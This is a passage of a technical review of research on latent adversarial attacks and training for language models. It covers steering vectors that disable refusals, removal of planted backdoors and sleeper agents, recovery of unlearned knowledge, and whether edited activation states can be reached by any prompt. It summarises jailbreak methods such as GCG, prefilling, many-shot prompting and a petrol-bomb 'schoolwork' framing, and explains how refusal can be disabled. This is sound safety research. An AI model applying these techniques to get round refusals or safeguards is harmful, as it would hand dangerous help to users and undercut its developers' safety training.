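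A large effect can also come from many minor directions together. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, halving the values of thousands of minor dimensions at an early layer changed the next-token probabilities about as much as completely randomising roughly four dimensions closely tied to the prediction.

### A vector and a behaviour

A successful search gives the adversary a vector and an example of what the model does under it. The vector may not be the model's internal switch for that behaviour. It would be in the two-activation example, where only movement along w matters. But *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports starting from one vector of Mack and Turner's kind and finding over 800, all at right angles to one another, that activated very similar behaviour. If all of these vectors work, no single one can explain the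 behaviour.

A direction's label doesn't reliably show whether steering with it will break refusals. Korznikov and colleagues also steered with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components people can name. One of the directions that most often broke refusals was labelled "brand identity". They found almost no similarity between the harmful directions and a known refusal direction.

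The search produces a perturbation δ, not a prompt. Projected gradient descent limits the length of δ at every step, but it does not check whether any text could produce the activations f(x) + δ.

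## Does training against latent attacks remove failures the trainer never saw?

Once an adversary finds an edit that makes a model misbehave, developers can train the model to behave well despite it. Casper and colleagues worry about unforeseen inputs rather than an attacker inside the network, so they judge a trained model by how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

### One step of training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) sets two optimisations against each other. With θ for the model's weights, their objective is

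min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The maximum is the untargeted attack from the previous section. The minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to make the good answer yᵢ likely, except that the edit δᵢ stays in place while this happens. A full step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of prompts through the first part of the model, f, to get their activations.
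2. Hold the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent to find a damaging edit for each prompt.
3. Hold the edits fixed, compute the loss on the good answers, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
4. Discard the edits and take the next batch.

Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted attack in step 2 instead.

The two-activation model from the previous section shows what one training step does. The model refuses a request when 3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second is above 5. A harmful request produces the state (2, 1), which scores 10. With a budget of 1.2, the adversary's best edit moves the state to (1.28, 0.04), which scores only 4, so the model complies. The trainer keeps that edit and changes the weights 3 and 4 to raise the score. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the edited state, so adding it once gives new weights of 4.28 and 4.04.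 The edited state now scores 5.6, and the model refuses. No other edit within the budget works on this request either, because the best one lowers the score only to 5.5.

The step can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. Suppose a harmless request puts the model in the state (1, 0.4). This state used to score 4.6, so the model answered, but under the new weights it scores 5.9 and the model refuses. Over-refusal is one reason to mix in training on harmless conversations, as Sheshadri and colleagues do with Llama-2. With Llama-3, they instead penalise the model for moving away from its original predictions on such conversations, and they found that this generally worked better.

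### Leaving the failure out of the training data

To test whether LAT fixes failures that the training data doesn't contain, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to give it backdoors, then fine-tuned it again on clean data without the triggers. In the second stage they compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the input, and with random activation changes of the same size as LAT's. They used the random changes as a control, to check whether searching for damaging edits works better than adding noise.

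The text experiments used perturbed word embeddings as a substitute for attacks on the input. So none of the language models were trained on adversarial prompts, and the experiments compare attacks at the first layer with attacks a few layers later.

Making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance, so they ran each method with several budgets, saved the model at several points, and checked which method gave the best tradeoffs. The figures that follow come from an earlier preprint of the paper, which they revised until July 2025. The final abstract keeps the overall claim that LAT "usually" does better than adversarial training on both robustness and ordinary performance.

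The clearest success was in image classification. The researchers planted eight backdoors in ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling photographs, so that it gave a wrong label when it saw a trigger. The trigger was a small patch of pixels for four of the backdoors and a natural feature of the image for the other four. The researchers also tested the models on 18 kinds of attack kept out of training. LAT produced all of the best tradeoffs. Measured by the area under the curve of best tradeoffs, its improvement was 68% greater than that of input attacks for both the held-out attacks and the patch backdoors, and 1.5% greater for the natural-feature backdoors. Training on small pixel changes made most models more vulnerable to the held-out attacks.

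The advantage was much smaller in text classification, where the model had to recognise descriptions of people getting hurt, using data from Ziegler and colleagues' project on high-stakes reliability. Each backdoor was a single mislabelled sentence that appeared 250 times in the training data. One described a robot doctor healing a patient but was labelled as describing an injury. On adversarial texts written by people, LAT improved performance by 1.1% more than embedding attacks did, and on the backdoors by 1.0% more. LAT did best where the tradeoff between ordinary and robust performance was fairly even, but other methods did better elsewhere.

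For text generation, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 good and 10,000 bad examples and added eight backdoors, each of which made the model produce a memorised nonsense sentence in response to a keyword such as "alpha". They then trained it on 10,000 good examples and measured whether it had become less likely to produce the bad text and the nonsense sentences. They repeated the experiment on two datasets, one from Anthropic and one called BeaverTails.

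On the Anthropic data, LAT was better than embedding attacks at removing the backdoors, but the two methods were about equally good at making the model forget bad text, perhaps because the good and bad examples were very similar. On BeaverTails, LAT was better at making the model forget bad text, but embedding attacks were better at removing the backdoors. Both experiments used the same eight backdoors, so it seems that how well LAT removes a backdoor can depend on training data unrelated to that backdoor.

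In some runs the backdoors became stronger. The model grew more likely to produce the nonsense sentence after the keyword, even though the second stage of training included neither. This happened with LAT, embedding attacks and random noise, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Casper and colleagues could measure the change because they knew the keywords. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't, and so can't tell whether more training will weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

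The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Casper and colleagues kept the layers that produced the best models after training, so their results describe LAT at its best layer. A developer could choose a layer by testing against known attacks, but that layer might not be the best against unknown ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that LAT was less predictable than input training and took more effort to configure.

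### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the paper's findings that adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it.

Training could strengthen a backdoor. Suppose testers find some prompts that set off the harmful behaviour because they resemble the trigger, and the model is then trained to behave well on those prompts. The model may learn to distinguish them from the real trigger without responding any less to the trigger itself. It would then behave well on all of the testers' prompts and still fail when the real trigger appears.

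LAT might avoid this because its adversary, like Jermyn's Surgeon, doesn't need the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors, each a secret keyword that made the model answer harmful requests. Sheshadri's team tried to remove the backdoors with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, and then with DPO while a latent adversary pushed the model towards the worse answer.

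They scored the answers with a reward model, a separate network that Rando and colleagues had trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. A higher score means a safer answer.

| Keyword | Original model, with keyword | After DPO, with keyword | After DPO and LAT, with keyword | After DPO and LAT, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
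| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left all five scores negative and made the first slightly worse. Adding LAT made a large difference in every model, and it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. Casper, who also worked on the paper, said in a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, that the results were "about as encouraging as they could be" in this respect. I think this goes too far, because the last two columns of the table still differ. If the training had completely removed a backdoor, the keyword should make little difference to the answers, but it still lowers the score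 by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Some of that may come from putting an odd string in the prompt, but in the apple-juice model the keyword originally lowered the score by about 8 points and still lowers it by about 4. The five models also don't include the sleeper agent itself.

The trainers didn't use the keyword or any of the backdoored model's own harmful answers, but they knew that the hidden behaviour was to give harmful answers, and they had a separate collection of harmful text to train against. A developer worried about a particular kind of failure could realistically be in this position, but it is quite different from discovering a failure that nobody had in mind. The same training might well miss a backdoor that made a model give subtly wrong medical advice, if the harmful text contained nothing like it.

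Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which don't need a description of the failure but seem to be less dependable than targeted ones. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested both on jailbreaks, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), a later variant, trains a model on statements from a personality questionnaire instead of harmful requests. The adversary edits the activations to make the model agree with an undesirable statement, and the model trains to keep disagreeing. If this makes the model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, then training examples can be quite different from the failures they prevent. But the trainer still has to decide which traits are undesirable.

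### Jailbreaks and the contribution of hidden layers

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and colleagues train models against embedding attacks, which take less compute to find than adversarial prompts. They ask whether a model trained only against embedding attacks also resists adversarial prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues included this method in their jailbreak experiments. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat extra refusal training on harmful requests paired with good and bad answers. They then added either adversarial prompts (a method called R2D2), embedding attacks, or embedding attacks together with latent attacks at four layers. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded, averaged over three training runs for the trained models.

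| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial prompts | With embedding attacks | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Prompt rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 17.7 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Answer started by the attacker (prefilling) | 27.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Optimised tokens (AutoPrompt) | 8.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
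| Optimised tokens (GCG) | 16.8 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 20.8 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Training compute, relative to refusal training* | 0 | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

Training on embedding attacks also protected the model against text attacks. GCG, which uses the gradient to choose tokens, succeeded 21.0% of the time after refusal training and 1.9% after training on embedding attacks, although the model had never trained on a GCG prompt. Training on adversarial prompts did slightly better against GCG and AutoPrompt but took about 700 times as much computation. The gap was smaller in processor hours, with the combined method using about 1/36 as many as R2D2.

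The latent attacks are responsible for much less of the improvement. Adding them lowered the success rate of GCG from 1.9% to 0.7%, but for the other attacks the difference was within the variation between runs or close to it. These results are good evidence that training against continuous attacks helps, but only weak evidence that it helps to attack the hidden layers as well. In Llama-3-8B, the combined method reduced the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8% and of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not report results for a Llama-3 model trained with embedding attacks alone, so we can't tell how much the latent attacks contributed.

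All of these rates may be too high. A language model graded the answers, and when Sheshadri and colleagues checked its grades, they estimated that in some cases most of the jailbreaks it had counted as successful had failed.

Over-refusal was measured by giving the models harmless requests written in a similar style to the harmful ones and searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. The original Llama-2 answered 97.6% of them, and the version trained against embedding and latent attacks answered 96.2%, more than the 93.6% after refusal training alone. Llama-3 went from 100% to 99.8%. On this test, at least, the models had not become safe by refusing everything, but they did lose some general ability. Llama-3's score on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, fell from 0.633 to 0.586.

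Nine times the compute of refusal training is still substantial for a large model, and all of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a form of LAT that makes both the attack and the defence more efficient, as an alternative to updating all of a model's weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues found their Llama-3 model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but some prompts still worked. In one, the user asked about the history of petrol bombs, supposedly for schoolwork, and then asked how to make one. Defences of this kind have generally held up much better against a fixed list of attacks than against people or programs that adapt their prompts to the defence.

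### Removed, suppressed or smoothed over

There are at least three ways LAT could stop a model from failing. It could remove the failure, so that the part of the network that produced the bad behaviour no longer exists or no longer does anything. It could suppress the failure, leaving that part in place but adding something that blocks it. Or it could make the model smoother, so that its output changes less under any modest change to its activations, even one unrelated to the failure.

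Training can stop a failure in different ways, and a model could pass the same tests after any of them. Suppose a model behaves badly when one activation goes above 8, which happens when the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048. Training could disconnect that activation from the bad behaviour, teach a later layer to recognise the bad behaviour and override it, or make all the later layers respond less to sudden changes. The override might fail if someone found a way to switch it off, and the reduced sensitivity might not be enough if a trigger changed the activations by more than the limit used in training.

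Sheshadri and colleagues started from the idea that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses bad behaviour, and hypothesized that LAT is better at removing it. Their most direct evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget something. A little retraining might bring all the knowledge back if it was only suppressed, whereas a model that has lost the knowledge should have to learn it again from the beginning.

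They made Zephyr-7B, another small language model, forget potentially dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security, using two existing methods, each with and without LAT. They then retrained each model on the same two examples up to 20 times. Two examples can't teach a model much biology, so if a model recovers much of what it lost, that suggests most of the knowledge was still there.

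The recovery was large. In one case, the original model answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text unlikely, reduced this to 37.4%, and gradient ascent with LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to guessing. After retraining on the two examples, the model trained with gradient ascent alone scored 63.0%, and the model trained with gradient ascent and LAT scored 55.4%.

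Averaged over all the experiments, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original for methods without LAT and 59.9% for methods with it. LAT therefore made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it still came back. This fits the knowledge being suppressed better than it being removed, although some of it may have been removed.

They also tried to make Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the original model's familiarity score was 0.575. Training it to forget lowered the score to 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it. Other ways of drawing out the knowledge, such as asking in Spanish, also worked less well after LAT. The forgetting therefore carried over to different kinds of question, but these tests only measure what the model says under new prompts. They did not retrain the Harry Potter models, so this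 result, unlike the biology test, can't distinguish removal from suppression.

The evidence on smoothness is less direct. Casper and colleagues found that LAT usually did better than training with random noise, which should also make a model smoother. This doesn't rule out smoothness as the explanation, because LAT could be doing better by smoothing the model in the directions to which it is most sensitive. Random noise of the same size as LAT's edits would hardly test those directions, since so little of its length lies along any one of them.

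*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) proposes a defence that adds random noise to the hidden layers that matter most for safety and trains the model to give its original answer despite the noise. It then blends the new weights with the old ones to limit the damage to general ability. The training lasts only 20 steps. Since the noise isn't aimed at any particular failure, any protection is more likely to come from smoothness than from the removal of a specific mechanism.

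Smoothing and removal may also overlap. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) changes the weights of image classifiers instead of their activations, searching for weights that still give a low loss when moved slightly in any direction. Although this smoothing is general, it changed the neurons involved in the backdoor more than the others, which weakened the backdoor.

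Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger could learn more by running the same input through the trained model with and without it and measuring how the activations differ. If LAT has removed the early part of the backdoor, this difference should shrink. If the difference remains but no longer causes bad behaviour, the change must be in the later layers. This comparison is much harder without the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing defences for classifiers often estimate the difference inaccurately and so pick out the wrong neurons. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the triggers for their five models, but they left analysing the mechanisms to later work and wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind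 bad behaviour.

For refusals, there is some evidence from inside the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* found that latent adversarial training concentrated a model's refusal in two components, which accounted for about 75% of the variance. It also found that this made the refusal easier to disable by removing a direction from the activations. If a model gives harmful answers once its refusal is disabled, the training can't have removed its ability to give them.

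## Can any prompt put a model into an attacked state?

Nearly every point in activation space is unreachable by any prompt. Even with no limit on length, prompts can be listed one after another, whereas vectors of real numbers are too numerous to list. A vector drawn at random therefore has zero probability of matching any prompt's state, but attackers don't draw vectors at random. They often build a steering vector from states that prompts did produce, so adding it to one prompt's state might give exactly the state of another. Ruling this out requires a proof, which starts from how prompts and states correspond in an unaltered model.

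### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that the map from a prompt to the state at its last token is almost surely injective. This means that, with probability one over the random initial weights, different prompts always give different states.

Their proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the model's weights θ as the variable:

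h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the state at the last token. The prompts collide, meaning they give the same state, when h(θ) is zero. A transformer built from smooth functions is "real-analytic" in its weights, which means that near any point it equals its Taylor series. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve drawn on a page has no area. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can choose weights that pass the last embedding through unchanged. If they differ earlier, we can make one attention head copy the earlier token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide, and the same goes for any finite collection of prompts.

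Nikolaou and colleagues show that training almost surely doesn't push the weights into a collision, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the end.

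### Recovering a prompt from its states

If each state belongs to at most one prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from its states. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token, moves to the second position and repeats.

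For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,256, this takes at most about 1.3 million trials, compared with the 10⁵¹ prompts of that length. SipIt also uses the gradient to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small, taking 28 seconds on average, whereas trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

The method still recovers the prompt from noisy states if the error in each state is smaller than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidate tokens.

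### Three theorems about steering

Mishra and colleagues apply the same kind of proof to steering. They add a vector v to the state at every position and prove that, for a random v, the steered state of one prompt, r(s) + v, almost surely can't equal the ordinary state of another, r(s′). This is unsurprising, because v would have to equal the difference between two prompts' states exactly, and there are only finitely many such differences.

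The usual steering vector, a difference of means, is a harder case because it comes from the model's own states. If each of the two contrasting sets contained a single prompt, a and b, the vector would be r(a) − r(b), and adding it to the state of b would give exactly the state of a. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each set. They also assume that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat models break the last assumption because software normally wraps every message in the same opening and closing markers. This probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because markers common to both sets cancel when we subtract one average from the other.

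An adversary could also choose the steering vector v so that the steered state matches another prompt's state at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely fails at the next position, because v stays the same while the difference between the unsteered state and the other prompt's state changes.

All three theorems are about adding the same vector at every position. The attacks that Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. use in training edit each position separately, so with a large enough budget they could copy another prompt's states exactly. There is no particular reason for a search for harmful behaviour to end at such a point, but these theorems don't rule it out.

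### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested the theory on three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They removed the refusal direction for ten harmful requests and added an "evil" persona vector for ten ordinary questions. SipIt recovered the prompts from the unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced a matching state.

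They then accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match. In most cases these tokens spelled out the original prompt, and without steering the model responded to it as usual, refusing the harmful requests. Stronger steering did not make other tokens a better match.

SipIt's tolerance for noise explains part of this result. SipIt recovers the original prompt after any edit shorter than half the gap between the closest candidate tokens, however much the edit changes the model's behaviour, so the test could not have come out differently for edits this small.

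SipIt also searches only prompts of the same length as the original. To try longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before each test request. With 32 or 64 of these examples, the Llama model could be made to comply, but its states moved further from the steered states as the number of examples grew, and were closest with no examples. In the other two models, the distances grew much less, but no set of examples brought their states close to the steered ones.

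In another test, they showed the Llama model the answer it had given under steering and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its states at those positions did not match the steered ones. A prompt can therefore produce the same output as an attack without reproducing the attacked state. Such a prompt isn't a useful jailbreak, since whoever writes it must already have the answer.

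These tests measure ordinary distance between states, which predicted behaviour poorly. The nearest prompt led to a refusal, while a prompt much further away led to compliance.

### Close enough to behave the same

Mishra and colleagues conclude that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". This claim is stronger than their theorems, which show only that no prompt reproduces the steered state exactly.

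Suppose we add a random vector of length one billionth to every state. The theorem for random vectors applies to this edit as it does to strong steering, so almost surely no prompt produces the resulting states. But the model's answers would be practically the same as those the original prompt produces without the edit. Because the theorem applies equally to this edit and to a jailbreak, we can't use it to determine whether the jailbreak has a counterpart in text.

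A model's choice of token normally stays the same across a whole neighbourhood of states. Suppose the highest-scoring token leads the next one by a margin m, and an edit of length d changes any score by at most K·d. At worst, the leader loses K·d and its rival gains K·d, so the same token wins for every edit shorter than

m / 2K

A prompt only has to produce a state within this distance of the attacked one, or in any other region that leads to the same answer. In the two-activation model from earlier sections, which refuses when 3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second is above 5, the successful attack ended at (1.4, 0.2). A prompt that produced (0, 0), or any other point where that sum is 5 or less, would prevent the refusal just as well.

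For a long answer, the state has to stay in the right region at each step, so the neighbourhood may be very small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that small rotations of an early activation had almost no effect on later layers, which is some evidence that the neighbourhood isn't always tiny. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states are to those real prompts produce.

Their more cautious claim is that successful steering doesn't demonstrate a vulnerability to prompts. This holds even without the theorems, because an edit to the activations is not an example of a prompt that works.

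### More prompts than places to land

There are so many possible prompts that we might expect at least one to put the model near any given state. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has roughly 2²⁰⁴⁸ prompts of 120 tokens, because each token encodes about 17 bits. If the model's activation vectors have 2,048 numbers each, dividing the activation space by the sign of each number gives about as many regions as there are prompts. Finer divisions need longer prompts, but not impractically long ones.

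| How finely we divide each number | Cells in the activation space | Prompt length at which prompts outnumber cells |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 2^2,048 | 121 tokens |
| 16 levels | 2^8,192 | 483 tokens |
| Every 16-bit value | 2^32,768 | 1,932 tokens |

The last row shows a limit of the injectivity theorem, which is about real numbers. If a computer stores each activation in 16 bits, there are more prompts of 1,932 tokens than vectors it can store, so some of those prompts must share exactly the same state at their last token. Rounding could also make a steered state exactly equal to a prompt's state, and an argument about sets with no volume can't rule this out.

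Such coincidences may still be far too rare to encounter in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and the smallest distances between states were larger than at full precision. But rounding weights is different from rounding activations, and 100,000 prompts is a tiny sample. Mishra and colleagues say their theorems don't cover rounding, but they got similar test results from a 4-bit version of their Llama model.

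Some cells may contain no prompt even if there are more prompts than cells. Doubling a whole number never gives 7, for example, even though there are infinitely many whole numbers to double. Prompts could likewise all map to a small part of the activation space.

In a common transformer design, there are some internal states that no prompt can produce. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows that no layer in this design can change the vector at a position by more than a fixed amount, however long the input is. This is because the model normalises the vectors before each attention and feed-forward step, which limits what those steps can add. After several layers, the total change is at most some constant C, so every state produced by text must lie within C of the embedding of one of the 128,000 tokens. If an edit moves a state well outside all of these regions,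 no prompt of any length can produce a state close to it.

This is a stronger kind of unreachability than the one Mishra and colleagues prove, since it also rules out prompts whose states are close to the steered state. But C is a worst-case limit, and the states that real prompts produce may fill only a small part of the region it allows. A steered state inside the limit could be close to some prompt's state or far from all of them.

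### Any output from some input

Jiang and Haghtalab's main result is a proof that transformers of this design are surjective, meaning that every possible output vector comes from some input. This seems to contradict the theorems about steering.

Their argument uses the same limit on what a layer can add. Imagine a layer that adds something between −2 and 2 to a single number x. Suppose we want an output of 10. If x is 8, the output is at most 10, and if x is 12, the output is at least 10. The output changes without jumps as x moves from 8 to 12, so it must equal 10 somewhere along the way.

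With thousands of numbers, the argument needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous function that maps a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. A layer with input x outputs x + c(x), where c(x) is what the layer adds. If y is the output we want, the function y − c(x) maps a large enough ball into itself, so some x in the ball satisfies x = y − c(x). The layer's output at that x is y. Since each layer can produce any vector, so can a stack of layers.

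The two results are compatible because Jiang and Haghtalab let the input be any sequence of vectors, whereas a prompt can only use rows of the embedding table. For any steered state, some sequence of made-up embeddings produces it, but almost surely no sequence of tokens does. An attacker who can supply embeddings of any size can therefore, in principle, put a later layer into any state that a direct edit could. Embedding-space attacks and attacks on hidden layers then differ in how large an edit they need and how easy that edit is to find.

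The results also differ in their targets, since Mishra and colleagues ask about a particular internal state, while Jiang and Haghtalab are mainly interested in outputs. In an experiment with GPT-2, Jiang and Haghtalab looked for input vectors that would make the final layer produce chosen texts. They used 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 strings of random words. Gradient descent found suitable inputs for all 45, taking about ten seconds per token.

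This is much more control than a prompt gives. The experimenters chose a separate input vector for every output token, whereas a chatbot's own output becomes part of its input as it writes. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that when the model's output vector is fed back in as input, surjectivity fails even for made-up inputs, because the second output vector must lie within a distance C of the first. Many pairs of outputs are therefore impossible.

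They describe surjectivity as vulnerability "in principle" and acknowledge that their theorems don't apply directly to attacks made with prompts. An input that produces a given output may exist without anyone being able to find it. An attacker also has to know the desired output in advance, although the model might supply the rest if the attacker forces only a compliant opening.

### What a prompt can make a fixed model do

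For someone who can only type, the outputs a prompt can produce matter more than the internal states it can reach. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studies these outputs using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. It defines the reachable outputs for a fixed piece of text as those the model can be made to produce by placing some string of tokens in front of that text.

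In one study, researchers took passages from Wikipedia and searched for strings of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen next token the most likely one. In three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage. It succeeded at least 85% of the time for targets among the model's 75 most likely tokens. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. The true rates could be higher, since a search can miss a string that works. These models are old now, but the result shows that a low probability for an output doesn't prove that no prompt can produce it.

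Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what a single attention layer can output when the attacker controls only some of its inputs. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), this limit grows in proportion to the number of tokens the attacker controls, so it rules out fewer outputs when the attacker's prompt is longer.

Steering often changes how a model responds in general, which is harder than making one token likely. A single refusal vector can affect answers to hundreds of requests, and a prompt that matched it would have to work on all of them. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, where one prompt has to produce the right answer to every query in a set. It proves that for some sets of queries, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted into every possible combination of answers if the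 prompt's length is limited by a polynomial in the length of the longest answer.

Counting helps explain why. A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows only about 2⁸⁴⁸ prompts of 50 tokens. Most combinations therefore have no corresponding prompt of that length.

Prompts that are much longer than the task have a different weakness. Yu and colleagues show that, with high probability, the model will then give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token, whatever else the query contains. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems, at least for certain models and tasks.

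Attention also limits what a prompt can do. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of information from different positions, with weights that add up to one. If a prefix takes 40% of the weight in a layer, the original tokens share the remaining 60% in the same proportions as before, as long as their own vectors haven't changed. The new output is then 60% of the old one plus the prefix's contribution. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), Petrov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a trained prefix can only bias an attention layer's output. The paper calls this a severe limitation, but in its own experiments, prefixes substantially changed the overall pattern of attention, and longer prefixes changed it more.

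Across a whole model, these effects combine into a more complicated change than a steering vector makes. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that we can describe any prompt's effect on an answer as an edit to the activations of the answer's tokens. That edit depends on the prompt, the model's weights and the answer so far, so it varies from token to token, unlike a steering vector. Even when a prompt and a steering vector have similar effects, we have little reason to expect their edits to match at every token.

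Replacing text with made-up vectors removes only some of the restrictions. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that optimised embeddings could do more than text, and that vectors inserted at every layer could do more than embeddings alone. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows that even an optimised prefix of made-up vectors can't turn a model that has learned to predict flips of coins whose bias is equally likely to be any value into an ideal predictor for coins that have one of just two biases. This doesn't conflict with Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, because the prefix has to work for every sequence of flips that might follow, whereas their input only has to produce one chosen output.

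Finding out whether a suitable prompt exists can be very hard. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of limited length achieves a given result is NP-complete, even for a single query. A proposed prompt is quick to check, but no known efficient method settles every case. Their proof uses transformers constructed to encode difficult logic puzzles, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for a typical chatbot. Jiang and Haghtalab note that attackers need to succeed only on some harmful requests, and the many jailbreaks already in circulation suggest that the difficulty of the search rarely stops them.

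## How can an attacked state be turned back into text?

When a tester makes a model misbehave by editing its activations, people who deploy the model only as a chatbot can fairly ask whether it would ever enter that state. That question no longer matters if the tester finds a prompt that produces the same behaviour. Testers can also try the prompt on other models, as Wen, Jain and colleagues point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023).

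Projection to text means finding a token sequence whose effect on the model is close to that of an attacked state. The effect can be the hidden state itself or the behaviour that follows from it, and these call for different searches. As before, f maps a text to activations, g maps activations to an output, x is the original prompt, δ is the edit and ỹ is the bad answer. The tester looks for a new prompt x′:

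match the state: choose x′ to minimise ‖f(x′) − (f(x) + δ)‖

match the behaviour: choose x′ to minimise L(g(f(x′)), ỹ)

The edit δ doesn't appear in the behaviour search. A tester can start that search from the attacked state or leave the state out, as in most jailbreak searches.

### Rounding to the nearest token

If the attack changes the embeddings, the simplest method is to replace each made-up vector with the nearest row of the embedding table. This doesn't work directly for a state at layer 20, because no table lists the states that text can produce there.

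Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An optimiser finds that the vector (0.6, 0.6) makes the model fail, and that the attack still works anywhere within 0.2 of that point. The tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both √(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.72, away, and the token at (0, 0) is 0.85 away. Rounding the vector to either of the nearest tokens therefore moves it more than three times the distance over which the attack is known to work. The rounded token could still work if it happens to lie in another region where the model fails.

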